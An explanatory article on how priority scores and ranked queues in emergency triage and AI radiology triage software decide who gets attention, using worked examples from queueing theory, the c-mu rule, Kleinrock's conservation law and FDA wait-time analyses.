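# How priority scores and queue order decide who gets attention

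## What a ranked queue is and when its order decides

A ranked queue is a list of waiting cases that staff serve in order of a priority score instead of order of arrival. Hospitals keep such queues for patients and scans, hotlines for calls, and online platforms for posts that users have reported. The score may be a number that a statistical model computes or a class that a nurse assigns. Organisations rank cases because, for at least part of the day, there are more cases than people who can look at them.

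A radiology department might receive 100 scans in a day and have staff to read 30. Software scores each scan for the likelihood of an urgent finding, such as bleeding in the brain, and the reading list runs from the highest score to the lowest. The radiologists start at the top and have read the first 30 scans by the end of the day. The scan in place 31 waits because 30 others scored higher and the department had no more radiologists on duty, not because anyone looked at it and judged that it could wait.

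### Triage, error and load

Hospitals ranked patients long before they had software to do it. Triage is the rapid sorting of patients so that those in most immediate need receive care first. In the United States the usual tool is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it, and the country had more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018. The triage nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention (level 1) and, if not, whether the presentation is high-risk (level 2). The nurse assigns stable patients to level 3, 4 or 5 by predicting how many resources their care will take, though abnormal vital signs can move a patient to a more urgent level.

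The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales give each level a time within which a physician should see the patient, but the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) does not. An ESI level therefore determines only the patient's place in the order, and the wait in minutes depends on who else is waiting and how many staff are working. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to set the level by how many beds are free instead of by the patient's condition, and that some level-2 patients, who should not wait, now have to. The current edition of ESI drops two questions from the high-risk step so that nurses will rate the patient without considering capacity. Setting levels by the free beds suggests that people who work with the scale already treat it as a way to decide who gets a bed, as well as a measurement.

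Under-triage means rating a case less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it more urgent. Studies that the association cites found 59% accuracy in assigning ESI levels. Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors of a tool that only separates urgent from non-urgent cases. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unflagged.

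Suppose that 10 of the 100 scans are urgent, and that the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 8 of the 10 urgent scans and, wrongly, 9 of the 90 others. The radiologists read those 17 first and fill their remaining 13 places from the other 83 scans in order of arrival. If urgency has nothing to do with arrival time, the averages come out like this:

| | Order of arrival | Flagged scans first |
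|---|---|---|
| Urgent scans that staff read (of 10) | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Non-urgent scans that staff read (of 90) | 27.0 | 21.7 |
| Chance of a reading for an urgent scan that the software missed | 30% | 16% |

The software nearly triples the number of urgent scans that get read. It also roughly halves the chance that the two urgent scans it misses will be read, because flagged scans take more than half of the day's places. Sensitivity and specificity don't measure this effect, since neither takes into account that staff can read only 30 scans a day. If staff could read all 100, every scan would be read even if the software made the same errors.

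Load, written ρ, is the work arriving divided by the work that staff can do, so the department above has a load of 100/30, or about 3.3. When load stays above 1, the backlog keeps growing unless some cases leave unseen. When load is below 1, staff eventually catch up, but waits grow steeply as load nears 1. A department whose average load is well below 1 can still have a long queue at six in the evening.

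### Why a sorted list looks like information

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over from a person into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A system can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the radiology queue, the software receives the image (acquisition) and computes a probability of bleeding (analysis). Choosing which of a hundred scans to open next is decision selection. A radiologist then opens that scan and reads it (implementation).

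Several classifications nevertheless treat sorting as part of gathering or providing information. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of how fair people find automation in judging, includes a table of automation levels. The table lists a computer that "gathers, filters, and prioritizes" material for a human under information acquisition, the earliest stage. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* groups triage notifications with risk scores and alerts, as outputs meant to inform.

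The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats ranking both as information and as part of decision-making. Its 2003 design standard for automation recommends, under "information automation", that an automated aid store and prioritise long lists of information or tasks. But the stated purpose is to minimise the number of decision alternatives, and under the separate heading of decision aids, the FAA asks for alternatives in a recommended order of priority. The classification matters because the FAA wants automation to go no further than suggesting a preferred alternative when a task carries greater uncertainty and risk. Designers will see no conflict with that limit if they regard sorting as information, but if they regard it as selection, they have to ask whether anyone really chooses after the suggestion.

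Sorting determines which scans a person reads first. It understandably gets the milder label, because it doesn't change any case and a person still makes every diagnosis, but that description is accurate only for scans considered one at a time.

A ranked queue is harder to check than an ordinary ranked list. A pilot with five diversion airports listed in order of preference can read all five and overrule the top choice in a few seconds. A radiologist can't check a ranking of 100 scans that way, because someone has to read both scan 64 and scan 12 to learn which belongs higher, and reading time is scarce.

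Radiology triage software shows the effect of queue order unusually clearly, because US rules allow it to do little more than influence that order. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such software as a medical device, created the category in 2018 for Viz.ai's ContaCT. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) covers software that notifies clinicians of time-sensitive images but does not mark or highlight any spot in the image. FDA's product definition adds that the device gives no information from its analysis "other than triage and notification". A radiologist who opens a flagged scan therefore learns little from the software beyond the flag itself, so the software does good or harm mostly by changing when scans are read.

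The product definition also mentions an AUC above 95%. AUC is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen urgent case above a randomly chosen non-urgent one, so it measures how well the tool orders pairs of cases, not how long anyone waits. The FDA takes performance seriously. In April 2026 it refused to exempt such software from review before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

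### From score to outcome

The argument that order acts as a decision depends on three conditions. First, staff cannot review every waiting case within the time that matters for it. Second, when they finish a case, they take the highest-ranked one next. Third, delay does harm, either because a patient's condition worsens by the hour or because the case expires, as when a caller hangs up or a post has already reached its audience. If all three hold, changing a score changes what happens to a person without anyone making a further choice.

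Suppose radiologists can read 30 scans a day, and a software update lowers one scan's score so that it drops from place 28 to place 34. The patient, the image and the radiologists are the same, but the radiologists no longer read that scan that day. Instead, they read the scan that moves up from place 31 to place 30. When capacity is fixed, every such change affects at least two people, and neither is likely to hear of it.

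The capacity line is the place in a ranked queue below which staff do not reach cases in time, or at all. In this department it runs between places 30 and 31. Because of this line, errors of the same size in a score can have very different effects, so the size of an error is not enough to predict its effect. A case that falls from place 60 to place 95 is unaffected that day, since neither place gets a reading. A case that falls from place 2 to place 9 is read slightly later. A case that falls from place 28 to place 34 loses its reading.

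The manager who chose to sort the list by this score did make a decision, and can be responsible for the resulting order. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) supports this view. It argues that a prediction in use works as a policy intervention, since bringing a model into an intake process changes what decision-makers do and, through that, what happens to people. But the manager chose only the rule, and did not compare the patient in place 30 with the patient in place 31. Their scores determined which of them came first, and the manager would probably be unable to say afterwards why.

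A more awkward reply is that every queue has an order. First come, first served also leaves 70 scans unread, and arrival time determines which ones without anyone looking at them. This is correct, and it means the argument can't show that a score is worse than arrival time. In the table above, the score does far better for most urgent patients. Liu and colleagues describe the fair comparison using Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning the manual rules and categories of eligibility an organisation would fall back on without a model. But unlike arrival time, a score embodies a judgement about the case, and that judgement can be wrong more often for some kinds of patient than for others.

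### Three queues

The faster a queue clears, the less its order matters. Suppose six scans are waiting and three radiologists are on duty, each taking five minutes per scan. The radiologists start three scans immediately and the other three five minutes later, so a scan's priority score changes its wait by at most five minutes. That delay matters little for a suspected wrist fracture, so the hospital could read such scans in any order without much harm.

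There are exceptions, such as a patient whose heart has stopped, for whom five minutes is a very long time. The Emergency Nurses Association tells triage nurses not to delay care by taking a full set of vital signs when a patient is visibly collapsing, which means that even sorting takes too long for such patients. Whether order matters therefore depends on how long the queue takes to clear compared with how quickly harm builds up, and harm builds up faster in some cases than in others.

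If 100 scans are waiting for a team that reads 10 an hour, all of them will be read within ten hours, and the order decides how long each one waits. Moving one scan from place 90 to place 10 brings it forward by eight hours and makes each of the 80 scans it passes wait six minutes longer. That may be well worth the delay if the scan shows a bleed, but not if the software was wrong and one of the 80 could not safely wait much longer.

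A capacity line can exist in this queue too, even though the team reads every scan. If a finding is treatable only within two hours and the team reads 20 scans in that time, the line for scans with that finding is at place 20. A patient with the finding at place 50 gets a correct diagnosis, but too late for treatment. A routine follow-up scan that can wait a day has no such line. A log showing only that staff read every scan would not reveal this difference.

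The original department, with 100 new scans every day and staff to read 30, never clears its queue. On the second morning, the 70 lowest-ranked scans from the first day compete with 100 new ones for 30 places. If scores are spread much the same way each day, the scan ranked 31st yesterday is now behind about 30 of the new arrivals, and it will be behind about 30 more tomorrow. It will not be read unless there is a quiet day or a rule that raises a scan's priority as it waits. The order of the queue now decides which scans are read at all. The hospital's records will contain a finding and a signature for each scan that a radiologist read, but only an arrival date for the rest.

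The cutoff at place 30 can be moved. Liu and colleagues point out that organisations often use predictions to triage limited resources when more resources might serve their goals better. In the example, ten extra readings a day would reach one more urgent scan if staff read scans in order of arrival, but only about a quarter of one more if they read flagged scans first, because the software has already moved most of the urgent scans up the queue. A good score therefore weakens the case for hiring if only urgent findings count. But the score does little for the patients the software missed, whose chance of a reading would rise from 16% to 28% with the extra staff.

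### What the freedom of staff amounts to

The most serious objection is that staff do not simply take cases from the top, since a radiologist can open any scan on the list. The FDA's definition allows for this: the device does not remove cases from the reading queue, and it runs in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for all cases. On this view, the order is advice, and the person who follows it has made the decision.

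Staff's freedom to read scans out of order is a stronger safeguard in a queue that clears, because someone will read every scan and staff can correct the order as they go. In a queue that never clears, seventy scans can stay on the list, formally open to anyone, and never be read. It is also hard to know whether to pick scan 64 without knowing what it shows. The list gives staff no reason to jump ahead to it, though a phone call from a worried ward doctor might.

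The device risks listed in the same FDA order include positive notifications delaying the review of other patients' images. Notifications could probably cause this delay only by changing which images clinicians open first. The FDA requires manufacturers to demonstrate effective triage, and gives a shorter time to review for prioritised images as an example. The conditions include no matching measure for the images that move down.

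In Europe, whether software informs a decision or drives it is also partly a legal question. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law draws this distinction by the manufacturer's intended purpose, while a system's practical influence depends on how clinicians behave. A statement that clinicians remain free to decide describes the intention, but not how often they use that freedom or for which patients.

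The argument holds even if staff sometimes depart from the queue order. If they open the top case four times out of five, a change in score still shifts a patient's chances, but by less. How much less is an empirical question. Comparing logs of the order on the screen with logs of the order in which staff opened the cases could show how often they depart from it. That frequency would not be enough to judge the objection, since a tired radiologist may skip down to an easy scan as readily as to an urgent one. The objection succeeds only if the departures bring forward urgent cases that the software scored too low.

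Logs are also weak evidence because high-scoring cases differ from low-scoring ones, and staff might have hurried to them under any order. A better test would change a case's place in the queue without changing the case. For instance, it could randomly shuffle scans with nearly equal scores, then compare time to reading and the patients' later health. If patients randomly placed lower wait no longer and fare no worse, staff are deciding who gets attention and the objection stands. If they wait longer, the size of the difference shows how much the order decides. The test would have to include the busiest days, because looking further down the list is easiest when the list is short.

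## What the score measures and what the queue should sort on

A priority score is supposed to put urgent cases first, but "urgent" can mean several things. It can mean the probability that a patient has the condition, or the condition's severity, which is the harm it would do if never treated. It can also mean the harm that each hour of waiting adds, or the benefit of earlier attention, which is how much of that added harm it would prevent.

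Suppose four scans are waiting for one radiologist, and each takes the same time to read. The figures below are invented. Harm is in points, and a death counts as 100.

| Suspected finding | Probability | Harm if never treated | Expected harm per hour of waiting | Harm per hour that a reading would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wrist | 90% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lung tumour | 40% | 90 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
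| Abscess, surgery already booked | 70% | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Collapsed lung | 30% | 60 | 3 | 3 |

Sorting by probability puts the wrist first, sorting by severity puts the tumour first, and sorting by harm per hour puts the abscess first. Only sorting by benefit puts the collapsed lung first. The patient with the abscess is getting worse faster than the patient with the collapsed lung, but the surgeon will operate at the same hour regardless of the report, so an early reading doesn't help. Multiplying probability by severity doesn't work either, because it puts the tumour first with 36 points and the collapsed lung second to last with 18.

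### A score that predicted the wrong thing well

The standard example of a score with the wrong target comes from US care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

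The score predicted what a patient would cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers say the likely reasons are barriers to care and how the health system treats patients. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

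Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a list without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation was an idealised correction, and the models they retrained achieved less. The top group was 14.1% Black when a model was trained to predict cost and 26.7% Black when one was trained to predict active chronic conditions.

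The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Changing the target from cost to an index of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. Doctors' discretion had corrected far less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

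### Risk and benefit

Even the corrected score ranks patients largely by need. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Sharma and Wilder (2024) tested this assumption in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, using data from five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery.

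In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain, and the job-training trial showed no such trend. Ranking people by predicted benefit clearly beat ranking them by risk only in the trial of class sizes. The other datasets seem to have held too little information to predict who would gain. When the researchers simulated a much better predictor by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance, ranking by benefit did better in all five trials. Risk is therefore a reasonable stand-in when nobody can estimate benefit well, but an organisation that uses it may pass over people it could have helped more.

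These trials compared treatment with no treatment, whereas many queues affect only how soon people are treated. Randomising people's places in a queue could help to measure the effect of delay. In *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026) propose assigning applicants for services such as housing to priority tiers partly by chance, giving those at higher risk better odds of a high tier. Officials then serve the tiers in order as usual. The method estimates the benefit of the service for people whose tier determined whether they received it. But it assumes that outcomes depend only on whether someone eventually receives the service, not on when. A hospital would have to drop that assumption to learn how much an hour's delay harms a patient.

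### The cμ rule

Even if the radiology department knew how much harm an hour's delay does to each patient, counting only the harm that a reading would prevent, it shouldn't always start with the scan where delay does the most harm, because some scans take longer to read. The cμ rule multiplies the harm per hour of delay, c, by the service rate, μ, which is the number of such cases that staff could finish in an hour. Staff serve the case with the highest product first.

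Suppose one patient loses 3 points for each hour of waiting, and their scan takes the radiologist 30 minutes. Another patient loses 2 points an hour, and their scan takes 10 minutes. Multiplying each hourly loss by the number of such scans the radiologist could finish in an hour gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the long scan and 2 × 6 = 12 for the short one. The short scan should go first, even though its patient loses less per hour. If the long scan goes first, the second patient waits an extra half hour and loses 1 point. If the short scan goes first, the first patient waits an extra ten minutes and loses half a point.

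Swapping two neighbours on the list doesn't change anyone else's wait, so the department can improve any list by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. When no such pair remains, the list is in order of cμ. This argument applies to a fixed list, but Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, credits Cox and Smith with what seems to be the first proof for a queue where new cases keep arriving at random.

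The rule is easy to use because it needs no forecast of how many cases will arrive. But it puts patients with complicated scans at a disadvantage, because when two patients have the same delay cost, the one who needs more of the radiologist's time always waits. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (2025) points out that the rule can also perform very poorly when waiting makes cases take longer to handle. A patient who deteriorates in the queue may need more work later, which makes everyone behind them wait longer.

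### Costs that rise with waiting

The cμ rule assumes that every hour of waiting does the same harm. Van Mieghem generalised it to harm that grows faster the longer a case waits. For each class of case, k, cₖ(a) is the rate at which harm is growing after a wait of a. Staff compare the oldest case in each class and serve the one with the highest μₖ × cₖ(a).

Suppose every scan takes an hour to read, so μ is 1. With each hour of waiting, the slope rises by 6 points per hour for an urgent scan and by 1 for a routine scan. An urgent scan that has waited one hour has an index of 6, so it goes ahead of a routine scan that has waited five hours but behind one that has waited seven.

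The generalised rule is greedy, because it always targets the cost that staff can reduce fastest at that moment. Van Mieghem argued that it is close to optimal when a queue runs near full capacity and the cost curves are convex, meaning they never flatten as the wait grows. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) proved a step that this argument had left unproven, under a somewhat stronger condition on the curves.

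Many medical deadlines don't fit this condition. If a stroke is treatable for only a few hours, delay does great harm until the window closes and much less afterwards. Applied literally, the formula would move the patient down the list just after the hospital missed the deadline. That might use a radiologist's time efficiently, but a hospital should choose that policy deliberately rather than adopt it as a side effect of the formula.

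### When urgency is only probable

Staff usually don't know which class a case belongs to until they have looked at it. A nurse's quick assessment can help, but it takes time that could go to treatment. *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022) studies when sorting is worth that time.

Software gives a faster but imperfect answer. In the earlier example of 100 scans, 8 of the 17 flagged scans (47%) and 2 of the 83 unflagged ones (2.4%) were urgent. If each hour of delay counts as 10 points of harm for an urgent scan and 1 for any other, the average harm per hour is 5.2 points for a flagged scan and 1.2 for an unflagged one. That ratio is about four to one, rather than the ten to one between urgent and other scans. Under the cμ rule, a flagged scan that takes five times as long to read as an unflagged one should therefore wait.

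*Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, by Argon and Ziya, considers two types of customer and a signal that gives the probability that each customer belongs to the more important type. If the harm from waiting grows linearly with time, serving the highest probability first beats any scheme with a finite number of classes. With only two types, a higher probability always means greater expected harm from waiting, so sorting by either gives the same order. The two orders can differ when a queue mixes several conditions, as the broken wrist and the collapsed lung show.

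The same ranking did poorly when Argon and Ziya simulated costs that grow with the square of the wait. It doesn't account for how long a case has already waited, so cases with a low probability can wait a very long time. Dividing customers into two classes worked well, as did an extension of the generalised cμ rule. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng have since developed a version of it called the Pcμ rule, which corrects for how often a classifier confuses one class with another.

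### Thresholds and classes

Chen and Dong (2021), in *Scheduling with Service-Time Information*, studied queues that give priority to short cases. They found that when such a queue is very busy, with load approaching 1, two well-chosen classes also do about as well as always serving the case with the least work remaining. Almost the whole backlog ends up in the lower-priority class, so the exact order of the cases above it matters little.

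A threshold can even be the best possible rule. Cho, Henderson and Shmoys proved this in *Scheduling with Predictions* (2022) for a simplified radiology queue, in which all scans are waiting at the start and take equally long to read. Partway through reading each scan, the radiologist discovers whether it is really urgent, and can then finish it or set it aside and open another.

Suppose the radiologist discovers halfway through that a scan is not urgent. Finishing it takes half a reading and ends a delay penalty of 1 point an hour, a return of 2 points per reading. A new flagged scan has a 47% chance of being urgent, in which case reading it ends a penalty of 10 points an hour. It takes about 0.74 of a reading on average, because the radiologist can stop halfway if it isn't urgent. That is a return of 6.4, so the radiologist should switch. For an unflagged scan, the return is only about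 0.5. The break-even point is an 11% probability of urgency. A finer score could still improve the order in which the radiologist opens scans, but the decision to switch depends only on whether the next scan is above that threshold.

Unlike the cμ order, the best threshold for flagging scans depends on how many staff are working. Suppose the original department, with staff to read 30 of its 100 scans, adjusts its software to flag 90% of urgent scans instead of 80%, and specificity falls from 90% to 60%. The software now flags 45 scans, which is more than staff can read. If they read those in order of arrival, they reach 6 of the 10 urgent scans on average, down from 8.3 before the change. With staff to read 60 scans, they would reach slightly more urgent scans under the looser setting, 9.3 compared with 9.0.

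Moving the threshold also changes who waits. The 8 urgent scans that the software already flagged were certain to be read, but now have a 67% chance. The chance rises from 16% to 67% for one more urgent scan and 27 non-urgent ones. The last urgent scan, which the software still misses, now has no chance of being read. A manager who thinks of the change only as a way to catch more urgent scans makes these trade-offs without considering them.

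Adding a class has similar effects, particularly when the class is for cases that the software can't place. In *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (1961), van der Zee and Theil proposed a separate "mixed" group for such cases, with limits that depend on arrival rates and service times. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a patient triage system with a simpler rule. Critical cases come first, then cases that the model left unclassified or classified with too little confidence, then urgent cases, then routine ones. The developers reason that a case isn't safe just because the system has no information about it.

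That reasoning justifies keeping unclassified cases off the bottom of the list, but not necessarily putting them ahead of urgent ones. Suppose all cases take equally long, and an hour's delay does 20 points of harm in a critical case, 5 in an urgent one and 1 in a routine one. If 10% of the unclassified cases are critical, 30% urgent and the rest routine, an hour's delay does an average of 4.1 points of harm, and they belong behind the urgent class. If 20% are critical and 30% urgent, the average is 6, and the developers are right to put them ahead of it. Under the developers' order, raising the model's confidence threshold would move more cases into the unclassified group, and patients whom the model had confidently rated urgent would wait behind them.

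## How priority shifts waiting time from one group to another

Moving some patients up a queue makes others wait longer, and under fairly simple conditions the minutes gained and lost are equal. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved this for queues where cases arrive at random. For each class of case, multiply the load it brings by its average wait, then add up the results. The total is the same whichever class staff serve first:

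Σ ρₖ × Wₖ = constant

Here ρₖ is the load from class k (its arrival rate times its average service time), and Wₖ is the average wait for that class. If every class has the same average service time, the average wait across all arrivals is also constant.

The law holds because a radiologist who keeps reading clears one minute of work every minute, whatever the order. The order therefore affects whose scans are in the backlog, but not the backlog's average size in minutes of reading.

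*On Kleinrock's Theorem* (Dijkstra, 1982) gives a two-line proof that reordering a queue doesn't change the total waiting time if each scan's wait is multiplied by its own reading time. Suppose a scan that takes 30 minutes to read is next to one that takes 10. If the long one goes first, the short one waits an extra 30 minutes, which adds 10 × 30 = 300 to the weighted total. If the short one goes first, the long one waits an extra 10 minutes, which adds 30 × 10 = 300. Swapping neighbours therefore leaves the total unchanged, and any reordering can be made through a series of such swaps.

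The unweighted total wait does fall, from 30 minutes to 10. A hospital can therefore shorten its average wait by reading short scans first. Reading urgent scans first shortens it only if those scans are also quicker to read.

*A Unifying Conservation Law for Single-Server Queues* (Ayesta, 2007) sets out when the law applies. The single server must never be idle while work is waiting, and the load must be below 1. The server must choose the next case without knowing how long that particular case will take. It must also either finish each case before starting another or have exponential service times, meaning that most are short, a few are very long, and the time already spent on a case gives no clue to how much is left.

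Under the conservation law, priority does not change total waiting time, but it is worth having if it reduces harm by moving waiting to patients whom delay harms less. Whether it does so depends on which patients are placed in each class.

### The wait in each class

Suppose one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, and software divides them into flagged and unflagged. A flagged scan interrupts the reading of an unflagged one, which the radiologist later resumes. Reading times are exponential with the same average, S, in both classes. Total load is ρ, and the load from flagged scans is ρ₊. The formulas in Virtamo's lecture notes, *Priority queues*, then simplify to:

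- First come, first served: W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)
- Flagged: W₊ = S × ρ₊ / (1 − ρ₊)
- Unflagged: W₋ = S / ((1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)) − S

The formula for flagged scans is the first-come formula with a smaller load, because unflagged scans never delay flagged ones. An unflagged scan waits for everything already in the department and for every flagged scan that arrives in the meantime.

In *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), who work at the FDA, applied this kind of model to radiology software. They used a typical sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 89%, based on the averages for 82 devices the agency had cleared. In their main example, one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average, load is 0.8, and 10% of patients have the condition.

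First come, first served gives an average wait of 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes. Of every 1,000 scans, 100 are from patients with the condition. The software flags 95 of these and 99 of the other 900. Flagged scans are therefore 19.4% of the total, and their load is 0.8 × 0.194, or about 0.155. Their average wait is 10 × 0.155 / 0.845, or 1.8 minutes.

An unflagged scan still has an average of 40 minutes of work ahead of it when it arrives. But during each minute it waits, another 0.155 minutes of flagged work arrives and goes ahead of it. The radiologist therefore opens it after 40 / (1 − 0.155), or about 47 minutes. Interruptions during the reading add nearly 2 more, for a total wait of 49 minutes.

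With the software, patients with the condition wait an average of 4.2 minutes (0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49.2), about 36 minutes less than the 40 minutes they would wait without it. Thompson and colleagues also mention a saving of about an hour at this load, which is impossible because it exceeds the original wait. The 5% of patients with the condition whom the software misses wait about 9 minutes longer than they would have without it.

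The gains and losses per 1,000 scans balance:

| Group | Scans | Change in wait for each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition, flagged | 95 | −38.2 min | −60 hours |
| No condition, flagged | 99 | −38.2 min | −63 hours |
| Has the condition, missed | 5 | +9.2 min | +1 hour |
| No condition, unflagged | 801 | +9.2 min | +123 hours |

Slightly more than half of the time saved goes to scans flagged in error. The scheme still helps patients with the condition a great deal, because almost all of the added waiting falls on 801 people without it. For each minute a flagged scan saves, an unflagged scan waits only about 14 seconds longer, because there are about four times as many unflagged scans.

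This exchange rate also applies to less strict forms of priority. *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues*, a 2018 paper, describes the possible pairs of average waits for two classes when staff finish each case they start. These pairs lie on a straight line between two extremes, in which one class or the other always goes first. A manager who finds strict priority too harsh can choose a pair between the extremes, but can't achieve a pair off that line without changing the staff or the work.

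Thompson and colleagues estimate the health effect of the time saved using a finding from stroke trials that for every 15 minutes sooner treatment starts, 3.9% of patients end up with less disability. At that rate, saving 36 minutes would help about 9 in every 100 stroke patients, and waiting 9 minutes longer would harm about 2 in every 100 stroke patients the software misses. This is a rough guide at best, because it assumes that the benefit is proportional to the time saved and that every minute saved before the reading is also saved before treatment.

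### Load, staffing and interruption

The extra wait for a missed patient is W₊ / (1 − ρ), the short wait of a flagged scan divided by the radiologist's spare capacity. At a load of 0.8, it is five times a flagged scan's wait, and at 0.95 it is twenty times. With the same software and reading times, the average waits in minutes are:

| | Load 0.5 | Load 0.8 | Load 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 10 | 40 | 190 |
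| Flagged | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Unflagged | 12.1 | 49.2 | 235.2 |
| All patients with the condition | 1.6 | 4.2 | 13.9 |
| Extra wait for a missed patient | 2.1 | 9.2 | 45.2 |

Flagged patients wait about as long when the department is busy as when it is quiet. A missed patient waits between a fifth and a quarter longer than under first come, first served at all three loads. At a load of 0.95, that adds 45 minutes to a wait of more than three hours.

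Thompson and colleagues conclude that the software is most effective in a busy clinic with few staff, and their model supports this. But a patient the software misses also loses the most time in a busy clinic. A hospital that buys the software because it is short of radiologists therefore has more reason than most to check on unflagged scans. Adding a second radiologist would reduce the software's benefit, mainly because everyone would already be waiting less.

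The savings also depend on whether a flagged scan can interrupt the one being read. The FDA team assumed it can, partly because this shows the software's greatest benefit. If the radiologist always finishes the current scan first, Virtamo's formulas give waits of 9.5 minutes for flagged scans and 47 minutes for unflagged ones at a load of 0.8. Patients with the condition then save about 29 minutes instead of 36, and those the software misses wait about 7 minutes longer instead of 9.

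In an FDA follow-up, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) found the same ratio. Interruption made both savings and delays about 1.25 times as large at that load, but this factor fell to about 1 when the clinic was very congested. Interrupting shortens a flagged scan's wait by less than one average reading time, a small part of the saving when scans would otherwise wait for hours.

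### Flagging everyone or no one

If the software flags every scan or none, all scans are in the same class. The radiologist then reads them in order of arrival, and the average wait is 40 minutes again.

For thresholds between these extremes, the conservation law implies that the average time saved by patients with the condition is the difference in wait between the two classes, multiplied by the amount by which the share of those patients flagged exceeds the share of all scans flagged. In the FDA example, this is 47.3 × (0.95 − 0.194), or about 36 minutes. If the software flags every scan, no scans, or a random 19.4%, the two shares are equal and patients with the condition save no time on average.

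As the threshold loosens from flagging no scans, the saving rises and then falls. Most of the scans flagged at first show the condition, but most of those added later are false alarms, which delay the true cases at the front of the queue.

### What errors cost

Mitzenmacher offers a general way to put a price on such mistakes. The price of misprediction, which Mitzenmacher (2019) introduced in *Scheduling with Predictions and the Price of Misprediction*, is the average wait when staff sort by predictions, divided by the average wait when they sort by the truth. (The formal definition in the paper has the fraction upside down, but the worked examples use it this way.)

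Mitzenmacher uses predictions of how long jobs will take to keep the average wait short. In one example, a fixed batch of jobs has exponentially distributed lengths, and each prediction is a random draw from an exponential distribution whose average is the job's true length. Although these predictions are very noisy, the average wait is only 4/3 as long as it would be if the true lengths were known. Serving the jobs without any information about their lengths makes the average wait twice as long as it would be with the true lengths.

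In a queue where jobs keep arriving, errors in equally noisy predictions add proportionally more time as load rises. The average job's total time, waiting plus service, is about 1.05 times what it would be with perfect knowledge at a load of 0.5, and 1.57 times at 0.99. But predictions also help more at high load. At 0.99, the average job spends 100 units of time in the system under first come, first served, 29 with predictions and 18 with perfect knowledge.

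In the FDA example, software that never made a mistake would flag only the 10% of patients with the condition, and they would wait 0.9 minutes on average. With the actual software they wait 4.2 minutes, so the same ratio is nearly 5, although the mistakes add only about 3 minutes and the software still achieves more than 90% of the possible saving. For the average wait across all patients the ratio is exactly 1, because the conservation law keeps that average at 40 minutes however bad the predictions are. Thompson and colleagues prefer to report differences in minutes, which clinicians find easier to interpret than ratios, and this example supports that preference.

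In Mitzenmacher's simplest model, a large fixed batch of short and long jobs, the extra wait from prediction errors depends only on the share of short jobs that the predictor labels long plus the share of long jobs that it labels short. If that sum stays the same, so does the extra wait, whichever kind of error is more common.

Chen and Dong reached a different conclusion for a queue that keeps receiving work and runs close to capacity. In their model, misclassifying a short job as long does more harm than the reverse. The backlog is nearly all in the low-priority class and contains a fixed number of minutes of work. Short jobs placed there by mistake increase the number of customers waiting, because the same minutes of work are then divided among more customers. A long job placed in the high-priority class does less harm because that class has capacity to spare.

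In one of their simulations, at a load of 0.95, the predictions explained only 3% of the variation in job length. The predictor wrongly gave high priority to 89% of long jobs but low priority to only 3% of short ones. The average queue was still 51% shorter than under first come, first served.

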